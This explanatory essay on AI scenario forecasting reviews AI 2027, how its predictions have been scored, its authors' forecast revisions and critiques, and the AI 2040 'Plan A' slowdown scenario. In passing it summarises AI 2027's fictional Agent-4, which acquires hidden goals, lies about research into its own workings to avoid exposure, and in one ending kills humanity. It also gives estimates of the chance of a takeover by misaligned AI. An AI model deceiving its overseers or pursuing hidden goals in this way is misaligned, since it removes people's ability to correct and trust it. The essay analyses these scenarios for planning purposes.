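The Suez set also contained the week-long blockage of March 2021, but Abdelwahed and colleagues did not count it as a success because they had used that event to set the program's thresholds. The set missed the stoppages at Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin, which all halted European plants when parts or materials arrived late. In the model, a company stops production only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock, which already exceeds the limit of five events. A short limit therefore favours sudden crises over problems that build up slowly, and it would exclude the labour ministry's ten-step path to overloaded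 offices.

Counting different endings works best with a few clear drivers. On the British scales, raising adoption from 3 to 4 would create a new scenario, so the program could return thousands and would treat them all as equally different. Yet summed across the six scores, the gap between Transformation Economy and Take-Off is only 8 points out of a possible 24, while the gap between Slow Burn and Take-Off is 17. CFG's team handled this by asking whether a difference would change anyone's decision, which still takes human judgement.

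The program also can't generate events that nobody has modelled. It missed Maersk's use of the railway across Panama because the model contained no railway. If an analyst in June 2026 had modelled slow progress using the lowest British capability setting, the program could not have produced a story in which AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, however long it searched.

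## Single dated timelines and how AI 2027 has been scored

A team that writes one future, rather than five fairly short ones, can date every step and attach numbers to it. Like the ministry's ten-step path, such a scenario will probably be wrong somewhere, but readers can still learn from where events diverge from it and whether they happen earlier or later than it predicted.

### Writing one path

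The writers start from the present and describe the next few months, asking what each important actor would do with the information and money it has. They then treat that period as history and write the next one. When a later period doesn't fit, they go back and change an earlier one.

Suppose the labour ministry's analysts write their timeline quarter by quarter. In spring 2027 a large bank stops hiring junior analysts, and that summer the ministry recruits 500 claims staff. When the ministry's analysts get to autumn, someone points out that parliament won't vote on the money until December. The ministry must either delay the hiring, which leaves its offices short of staff, or find the money in an existing budget. The analysts would probably not have noticed this problem if they had used a grid of four futures for 2030.

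The numbers in a scenario need separate support. If unemployment claims double by October in the story, readers can dispute the figure only if a note explains its source, such as the 2020 surge or a model of how quickly banks replace staff.

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became a researcher at OpenAI, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario for AI up to 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with anticipating models that reason in writing before they answer, the use of more computing power when models answer, sweeping controls on chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million. They concede that it also got many things wrong. For example, AI propaganda has been less effective than Kokotajlo feared. This list of successes is their own assessment and has no matching count of failures, so readers can't calculate a hit rate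 from it.

When Kokotajlo and colleagues announced AI 2027, he admitted he had meant to continue his earlier story as far as AGI but had "chickened out". He has also said the new scenario felt more speculative to him than the earlier one did when he wrote it. The earlier story mostly extended business as usual, while AI 2027 does that for about two years and then tries to describe an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

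Between the two scenarios, Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster and later a co-author of AI 2027, helped run a workshop on writing such scenarios, which he describes in *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*. Each participant wrote a five-stage path from the present to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. In groups of three, they then read each other's paths and estimated when they would expect superintelligence if they saw a path come true up to a given stage. They answered similar questions about the chances of a good future and of humanity losing control.

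Suppose a participant expects superintelligence in 2035. She reads the second stage of a partner's scenario, in which AI agents do most routine programming, and still says 2035. At the third stage, in which AI runs most of a laboratory's experiments, she changes her answer to 2030. She has learned that the second stage wouldn't change her forecast and that she should watch for the third.

Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in a feedback form called the workshop a good use of their time, and they generally valued the writing more than the discussion. Lifland thought it helped mostly by getting people to do something they already wanted to do. Romeo Dean, another future co-author, helped run a version for a student group. This version dropped the estimates about each other's scenarios and added forecasts for seven benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). The organisers thought dropping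 the estimates was an improvement but would have used only about three benchmarks. None of this feedback shows whether anyone's forecasts improved.

### The story of AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dean, Thomas Larsen and Scott Alexander published AI 2027 in April 2025. They wrote it period by period up to an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Alexander rewrote the result in a livelier style.

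The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field and focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026, its Agent-1 model helps the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone. In mid-2026, China starts to merge its companies' research and build an enormous data centre. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal the model in February.

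In the scenario's March 2027, Agent-3 is a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times. Yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still need computing power and extra programming brings diminishing returns. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the factor of four an uncertain best guess. They add that about half of past progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, so overall progress is only about twice as fast.

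OpenBrain then trains its models in the skills they still lack, such as judging which experiments are worth running. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and progress in algorithms is about 50 times as fast. AI 2027 calls this speed-up the AI R&D multiplier, and in the summary on its website the multiplier reaches 2,000 at superintelligence.

Agent-4 has also acquired goals that OpenBrain never intended. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of subjects the company couldn't tell honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Researchers discover that it has been lying about research into its own internal workings, probably because that research would expose it. The news leaks, and a small group of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

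The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues with its AI because China is only months behind. The AI gains influence in government and the army, helps to build a robot economy, and kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to a less capable model, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. It eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials, which happens to use its power fairly well. The race ending was finished first, and the slowdown ending was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

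AI 2027 supports its main numbers with separate forecasts of when AI will automate coding, how fast progress will be after that, how much computing power will be available, what goals the systems might acquire and how well companies can protect their models from theft. Many of its notes contain forecasts that anyone can check, such as a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems.

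### Scoring the first year

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a pace multiplier, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast.

The leading company's valuation is an example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in early April 2025. AI 2027 has the leading company reaching $500 billion in June, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months. Dividing the scenario's time by the real time gives a multiplier between 0.33 and 0.5, and Lifland has since put the group's own figure at 0.44.

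| | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research due to AI | On course for 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | At the end of 2025, about what the authors had first assumed for the start of the story |

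AI 2027 clearly overestimated progress on SWE-bench. It predicted a score of 85% when the best score was already about 72%, but models gained only 2.5 of the expected 13 points. The best score still hadn't reached 85% by the end of the year. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction.

The last row has the worst multiplier, 17%, but a multiplier can be low even when progress matches the prediction, if the starting estimate was too high. Suppose a forecast put the speed-up at 1.2 at the start and 1.4 a year later, but the true figures turned out to be 1.05 and 1.25. The speed-up rose by 0.2, as predicted, but measured from the original 1.2 it rose by only 0.05, which gives a multiplier of 25%. These numbers are invented, but Lifland and Kokotajlo say something like this happened. They lowered their estimate of the starting speed-up after a randomised trial by METR found that early-2025 AI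 tools slowed experienced programmers down.

Overall, they put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They combined the predictions by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which they consider a less direct sign of what AI can do. Their choice is reasonable, but it makes the scenario look less accurate, and the method alone can shift the result by ten or twenty points.

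They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace. AI agents had appeared but struggled to gain wide use, while coding agents had spread quickly among programmers. One prediction that affects the plot was wrong. OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind it in the scenario, but the real gap between the leading companies was two months at most. A company with such a small lead would find it harder to slow down on its own.

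The multiplier also gives rough new dates. In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between about 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. This method assumes that events are following the scenario's course, only more slowly.

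### From 75% to five months ahead

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own calculations. AI would automate coding in mid-2027 at that 75% pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that progress accelerated by that much, because the authors changed what they counted. They removed the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and some of the predictions about computing power. They also scored the speed-up of AI research separately for public and internal models. However, the leading company's valuation did catch up with the scenario by the spring.

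Their largest error by then was about public attention to AI, which had hardly risen according to the survey they had chosen. They thought AI was much more prominent than a year earlier and wondered whether they had picked a poor measure. A reader objected that they were trusting their own impressions over the data, and that those impressions came from people unusually interested in AI. Kokotajlo agreed that the chosen metric deserved more trust, and suggested that public attention did not belong in a measure of how fast AI was advancing.

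AI 2027 also did poorly on China. Its mid-2026 chapter is called "China Wakes Up", but the authors saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. They also thought the leading companies' security was worse than OpenBrain's.

The newest figure comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and reported on 5 November. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the combined benchmark score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed.

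Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). In AI 2027, overall progress roughly doubles in March 2027, so a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 is early. They estimate that it is five months ahead of the scenario.

This result is surprising for a metric that scored 17% in February. METR estimates that the acceleration had begun four months earlier, although it thinks other causes probably contributed at first. Outsiders can look up a company's revenue, but they have to infer how much AI speeds up its research, and that inference can change a great deal within a year.

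The new estimate could change too, and all of these findings concern only one company. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. At 1.1, AI would account for a factor of only 1.08, which is hardly an acceleration. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that the public version of the report omits the specific evidence.

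Progress looks less dramatic when measured by time horizons. Under AI 2027's original timelines model, AI that keeps up with the scenario would, by the end of 2026, succeed 80% of the time on programming tasks that take a person about three working weeks, or 120 hours. METR's November figure for public models was up to 27 hours, at a success rate of only 50%. The comparison is rough, because unreleased models may be well ahead of this and METR has changed its tasks. It still seems wrong to say simply that the world is now ahead of AI 2027.

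### Outside assessments

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) was the earliest of these checks and one of the most favourable. It put reality about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025 and counted every prediction for August as essentially fulfilled. The August count is too generous, since SWE-bench scores were still far from the predicted 85%. The paper did note that the August predictions were the easiest to verify.

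The forecasting company FutureSearch was the most cautious participant in the original timelines forecast. In the company's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026), one of its forecasters compares the story with real events and finds an unnerving number of parallels. In the scenario, for example, training a model to program also makes it a good hacker. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview could discover thousands of serious software flaws without help, as a by-product of general improvement, and gave only about 40 organisations access to it. The scenario's Agent-2, which its fictional developer also withholds from the public, arrives in January 2027.

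Some of the parallels are looser. In the scenario, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions inside OpenBrain in May 2027. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to designate the whole of Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which a federal judge later blocked. Both involve politics and safety, but many stories would contain matches that broad. FutureSearch admits that a story is hard to score for accuracy. Despite the parallels, it moved its own median forecast for a superhuman coder by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

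An independent tracker, run by someone in Hamburg with no connection to the authors, breaks the scenario into 53 predictions. In spring 2026, it rated them as follows:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's headline figure is 51%, the share of the 53 predictions (27) that are confirmed, ahead or on track. The share is 61% without the nine untestable predictions, and 32% if only confirmed predictions count. The count gives a prediction about office software the same weight as one about the automation of research. The tracker's author sees a pattern in which risks arrive before the capabilities that should produce them. But finding thousands of software flaws is itself a capability, so the pattern may only mean that hacking advanced faster than SWE-bench scores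 did.

These assessments differ mostly because they measure different things. The tracker counts claims, FutureSearch looks for resemblances between the scenario and real events, and the authors measure how fast progress is moving relative to the scenario. Speed is probably the most useful of the three for a planner, because it yields a new, if debatable, date.

### How the authors' own dates moved

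Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their forecasts several times. The table gives their medians, the dates by which they thought each milestone had an even chance of being reached. The milestones differ from row to row, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, for the intelligence explosion | 2030, for a superhuman coder |
| January 2026 | Late 2029, for the automation of coding | Early 2032 |
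| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About a year and a half earlier than in January |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 | The same |

The dates moved later during 2025 because progress was slightly slower than the forecasters had expected and because they improved their models. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why the dates then moved earlier. METR had revised its measurements, new models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought automating coding would require from three years to one. That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or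 a little over six months.

The November change was much larger. In August even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November below 4%. In the update, all the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They count AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather keep them than a team of the best human ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

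In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks much of the news should have surprised nobody, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

Frequent revision can be a reasonable response to new evidence. But a ministry that had tied its budget to Kokotajlo's median would have had to postpone its programme by well over a year and then bring it forward again, all during 2025 and 2026.

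### Criticism of the model, the title and the style

In 2025 a pseudonymous critic published a long attack on the model behind the dates. One complaint concerned its assumption, in some of its runs, that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

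The model therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in about four years wherever it starts. Suppose coding is automated at a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year. The model gets there in about 34 months if it starts from one hour, and in about 42 if it starts from one minute, a horizon 60 times shorter. With a constant doubling time of five months, the shorter starting horizon would add 30 months instead of seven or eight. Much of the forecast therefore came from the assumption that doubling times shrink, though readers might have attributed it to the data.

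Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to change the write-up. A graph the authors had shared also contained an error. In their February review, time horizons were moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. The group released a new model in December 2025. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows how long a horizon would amount to automated coding.

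They added two other methods, based on company revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In a simple version of the uplift method, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo assumed an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the date is around May 2028. Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of 4. If that figure is accurate, the 3.5-month doubling time derived from the company's surveys gives about nine months and a date in mid-2027. This model is easier to check than the old one, but the answer depends heavily on whether programmers can judge their own productivity.

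The original model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland said 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes. In August 2026 his forecast was again later than the new model's, by a smaller margin. The METR report then suggested that the new model had underestimated the pace of progress.

The title causes a different problem, because people read it as a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2027. At the launch, *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. The group kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. His coauthors had later medians, and *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, with about four-fifths of the possibilities being slower. In November 2025 the group added a note to the website to make this clear,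 but a note is less prominent than a title, and a less precise title would have needed much less explanation.

The method may also make the path too fast. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking six. A writer who picks the most likely duration for every step gets a total of 20 months. But the chance that all ten steps are quick is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and the most likely total is 36 months, with four slow steps. The story's final date can therefore be much too early even when each step's duration is the most likely one. Writers could avoid this by working out a realistic total first and then putting some delays into the story.

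The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, found the text vivid, with flourishes that reminded him of a thriller, and quoted a passage in which a troubled president wonders whether the AIs are flattering him. When a scenario is written in this style, readers can't easily tell which details the argument needs. Kokotajlo and colleagues address this partly in their notes. In one, they say they aren't at all confident about the type of contract OpenBrain signs with the Department of Defense, and chose it only to be concrete. The website also has a summary that lists eight main conclusions and links several of them to the supporting forecasts.

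These labels help readers who look for them, but most details have none. Dewar's test for load-bearing assumptions would help more. If nobody steals Agent-2, OpenBrain has a longer lead over China, but it would probably still face pressure to continue, because it has American competitors and the real American companies are very close together. If AI can't speed up AI research very much, there is no superintelligence in 2027 and neither ending happens. AI 2027 could have marked the research speedup in the text as essential and the theft as one of several ways to create a close race.

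### What the early steps can test

Most of the predictions scored so far concern the part of the scenario in which existing trends continue. People can agree on these predictions and still disagree completely about 2030. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, forecast how AI would progress during 2025. Those who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Accurate benchmark forecasts were therefore no sign that someone was right about the longer run.

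The respondents also made mistakes similar to those in AI 2027. Their median forecast for SWE-bench was 88%, but the result was 80.9%. Their revenue forecast was much less accurate than that of Kokotajlo's team. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

A small calculation shows how much an early success should count. Suppose an analyst at the labour ministry gives the scenario's explosive path a 20% chance. She thinks its predictions for 2025 had a 90% chance of coming roughly true if that path was right, and a 70% chance if progress was going to be gradual. After seeing them come true, she should raise her 20% to only 24%:

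(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.24.

The speed-up that METR estimated is different, because the two views lead to different predictions about it. If she considers it five times as likely on the explosive path as on the other, her 24% becomes about 62%. If she doubts the estimate and treats it as only twice as likely, she gets 39%. The workshop's question about each stage let participants have this argument before the evidence arrived, when nobody knew which side it would help.

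Lifland expects more evidence of this kind before AI can do most research, but worries that people won't change their minds because none of it will be conclusive. An appendix to AI 2027 explains why its forecasts become substantially more uncertain after 2026. Other dated timelines can't be fully scored yet either. A two-year scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, still lists AGI by 2027 as "open" and the intelligence explosion of 2027 to 2029 as "pending".

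Even a lasting speed-up would support only one part of the later scenario. It would leave open whether each improvement makes the next one easier or whether shortages of computing power stop the process. It would also provide little evidence about whether a model would acquire hidden goals, whether its developers would notice, or what officials would do if they did.

The labour ministry has a further difficulty, because hardly any of the scored metrics concern employers. Research at an AI company could double in speed during a year when unemployment claims stay low. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for the first half of 2027, and the hiring of programmers nearly stops only in July, when the company releases a cheap version of Agent-3. A ministry that took this path seriously would learn of the research speed-up months before the layoffs, but would get almost no warning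 from the release itself.

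## Scenarios written to test a policy

AI 2027 described an alarming future but gave governments little advice on how to avoid it. For its next scenario, the AI Futures Project chose a policy first and then tried to write a believable story in which the policy succeeds.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) explains the method. Whoever proposes a policy writes a detailed, plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether any actor could do better by acting differently, given what the others are doing. If a company in the story could gain by breaking a rule, the writer has to let it break the rule or explain why it doesn't.

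Suppose the labour ministry promises to retrain everyone who loses a job to AI. In the scenario, 50,000 translators and junior programmers start a two-year bookkeeping course, but by the time they finish, AI does the bookkeeping too. The ministry switches to plumbing and care work, so the writer has to find 50,000 vacancies, estimate how so many applicants would affect wages, and guess how soon robots could do those jobs too. The AI Futures Project gives retraining as an example of a bad analogy. Earlier machines pushed workers into new occupations, but AI that can do all knowledge work might take those too.

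The retraining story fails because of its assumptions about AI. If employers adopt AI over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the bookkeeping course might do some good. A failed story is therefore evidence against a policy only for futures like the one it assumes.

Some strategies set a goal but don't say what to do after reaching it. Many people want the United States to beat China to AGI, for example, and the AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern asking what would come next. If America won by a year and China responded with an emergency programme, America could spend that year sabotaging the programme, lobbying the United Nations to ban rival systems, selling China a licence, or enjoying fast growth until China caught up. These choices would lead to very different futures.

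Other policies fail to address the main problem. The group tests liability law, which makes developers pay for harm their systems cause, against the crisis in AI 2027. OpenBrain suspects that its best model has goals of its own, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company must either continue and risk losing control of the model or stop and give up its lead. A liability law might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it hardly affects this choice. The group accepts that the law could work well in a different scenario, where criminals misuse AI and the courts still function. For a modest measure like this, it suggests finding a scenario in which the measure matters, then asking how much the writer had to change the expected course of events to make it matter.

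One reader objected to the equilibrium question because some leaders act from pride or whim, so an account that treats their countries as rational will mislead. The AI Futures Project allows for ignorance and failures to coordinate if the writer states the reason. But a writer who needs a convenient decision can usually find a reason for it in some leader's character.

### A pause that needed inspectors

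The group's best example comes from its own drafting. The writers wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder, but then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which didn't exist. So they went back and added a crash programme to develop it, named after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines. This also changed what they thought governments should do now.

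Scott Alexander, who contributed to the finished scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. By Dewar's timing test, a government that wants the equipment for a deal in 2029 has to start preparing it in 2027 or 2028, before it knows whether the other side will negotiate.

Even if the plan's success story is far-fetched, verification research would still be useful, including to people who reject the rest of the plan. A full shutdown of AI development needs it at least as much as a slowdown does. In one of the group's less hopeful stories, talks fail because China insists on checking American compliance itself and the United States won't admit Chinese inspectors.

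### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the finished scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, on 9 July 2026. *Plan A* assumes that without intervention superintelligence would arrive around 2030. In the story, the American president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029, China accepts, and the slowdown delays superintelligence until 2040.

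*What Is AI 2040?*, a summary by Hamamoto (2026), describes a deal that relies on simple checks in its first year. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, and each country inspects the other's sites. All new training runs stop, though existing models keep running. Most other countries soon join, forming a body called the Consortium.

Training resumes in 2030 under four principles:

- Developers slow down whenever they need more time to be confident of safety.
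- They publish almost all their research, so outsiders can see how each model was trained.
- Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- Progress comes from larger data centres rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't make the world forget an algorithm.

By 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium pauses further gains while researchers work on making AI trustworthy. Careful progress towards superintelligence resumes in 2040.

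The threat behind the deal is "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, within reach of the rival's forces. If the deal collapses and America moves to seize the Chinese sites, China destroys the chips there, and America does the same in Mongolia if China moves to seize the American sites. A country that breaks the agreement therefore loses much of its own computing power.

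The authors compare this plan with other ways the United States could respond. Lifland estimated how each would turn out if a government attempted it from early 2029, and five of the authors estimated how likely each was to happen. Hamamoto gives the figures:

| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
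| B: sabotage China's programme and spend the time on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at almost full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

This comparison includes no estimates for Plan S, an indefinite halt. The authors think it might be better than Plan A, but they expect a halt to break down within a decade or so, with less safety research completed by then. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D.

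### Where the recommendation ends

The AI Futures Project recommends adopting Plan A and predicts what would happen if it were adopted. Similarly, the labour ministry recommends a benefits law and predicts that, under the law, nobody will wait more than a month for payment. A critic could refute that prediction by showing that the offices would still be overwhelmed, but not by arguing that parliament will never pass the law, even if that is true.

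Plan A acknowledges that a president is unlikely to propose it, but that doesn't refute the plan. A stronger criticism would show that China would refuse a serious offer, that either side could hide enough chips to win, or that ten extra years wouldn't make AI safe.

It is harder to tell where the recommendation ends and prediction begins. Alexander explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably. On that reading, China's acceptance in 2029 is a prediction. But governments have to keep implementing the plan for eleven years. In 2031, for instance, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban, provided the United States adopts one too. The authors could be predicting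 that such disputes would end this way, or only saying that they should.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, emphasizes this episode. International agreements, such as the World Trade Organization's, usually include a procedure for settling disputes so that the parties don't resort to raw power. Plan A has detailed rules for seeing and destroying computing power, but no rule for deciding what the Consortium should ban. Without one, a government might reasonably refuse to make its economy vulnerable to a rival.

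A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better procedure, and believed that even loose bargaining with open research would improve on the present race. This is a reasonable defence of Plan A against Plan D, but it doesn't show that the bargaining would produce the wise decisions in the story.

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes a related complaint from Richard Ngo, who helped to critique the drafts. Ngo called the scenario an optimistic forecast and found it hard to tell which events the authors wanted and which they had included for realism. For example, he would prefer a slower transfer of power to AI than the one around 2040. Mowshowitz thinks the authors would too, but a reader could easily mistake the scenario's pace for their advice.

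*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) partly concedes this. It expresses regret that description and recommendation were not separated more clearly, and calls the problem an inherent difficulty of the format. The supplement *Plan A Assumptions* was written partly to deal with it, and Larsen has referred readers to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. A supplement helps readers who look it up, but marking these parts in the margin of the story itself would have reached many more.

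### Would the deal last?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on. The objection seems too strict about adoption, since anyone analysing a proposed law has to suppose that it passes. It is much stronger when applied to the years after adoption, because Americans elect a president in 2032 and 2036, and each winner has to decide whether to keep the deal.

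Friedman cites the authors' own estimate that the agreement has roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, equivalent to a risk of about 6% a year. Lifland's 72% may cover both deals that last and deals that fail. If so, lasting deals could contribute at most 52 percentage points, even if they always prevented a takeover. Failed deals would have to contribute the other 20, so they would need to prevent a takeover at least 42% of the time (0.20 ÷ 0.48). Lifland's figure for an uninterrupted race is only 25%.

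The estimates therefore seem to imply that a broken deal leaves the world much safer than no deal. That may be right, because there would have been several more years of safety research by then and each side could destroy the other's data centres. It could also be wrong if the collapse set off a race between governments that had spent years building enormous computing capacity. The main story follows a deal that survives, so readers can't use it to judge whether the implication is right.

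China's motive is also uncertain. In the story, China accepts partly because it is losing. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and argues that Chinese leaders probably wouldn't see it as fatal, given their country's strength in batteries, robots, electricity and many other areas. The plan's author conceded that the argument weakens if China catches up or doesn't realise the danger, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

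The same critic applied the equilibrium question to privacy. Plan A gives governments physical access to most AI activity, in a world where nearly all business runs on AI. Use that providers keep no record of is exempt, but the plan limits this fully private use to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s (a standard AI chip), a millionth of the 100 billion allowed for use without that protection. The deal includes an elaborate deterrent against secret training, but hardly anything to stop a government from dropping the privacy rules once the equipment is in place.

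The author who replied accepted that governments could switch to a more authoritarian version of Plan A, but argued that the danger is worse under every other plan except a shutdown. Plan A would spread AI among more companies and countries, and let the public see how developers train it. The author also offered to allow much more private use and to drop the plan's ban on powerful open-weight models. If the plan can work without these restrictions, the authors could have said so in the story.

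The economics have drawn criticism too. In the scenario, American output grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, and a dividend for every adult rises from $45,000 that year to about $1 million in 2035. Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who doubts that any realistic scenario includes growth like that. Mowshowitz also finds the projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive without them. Technically it might, but voters who receive a million dollars a year have a strong reason to keep the deal, and with ordinary growth the politicians defending it would have much less to offer them.

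The dates in AI 2040 no longer match its authors' forecasts. The scenario has the deal in 2029 and, in a world without one, the full automation of AI research in 2030. Hamamoto reports that on 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that his personal guess was about a 50% chance of full automation by the end of 2028. A success story based on that date would need a deal before 2029, possibly before the verification equipment was ready. In August the group had already suggested that starting with domestic regulation and extending it to other countries later might be better. That makes sense if time is short, because a government can regulate its own companies without waiting for a treaty.

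### Backcasting from 2045

Backcasting, which works back from a desired future, suits people who know what they want but haven't chosen a policy to scrutinise.

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024, where RAND and the Long Run Institute used scenarios to test policy. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. The organisers gave them two scenarios set in 2045. In Rising Choir, an AI tool supports local production and direct democracy from the village to the international level. In The Singularis, a less decentralised world, people who have enhanced themselves with AI live in harmony with people who haven't.

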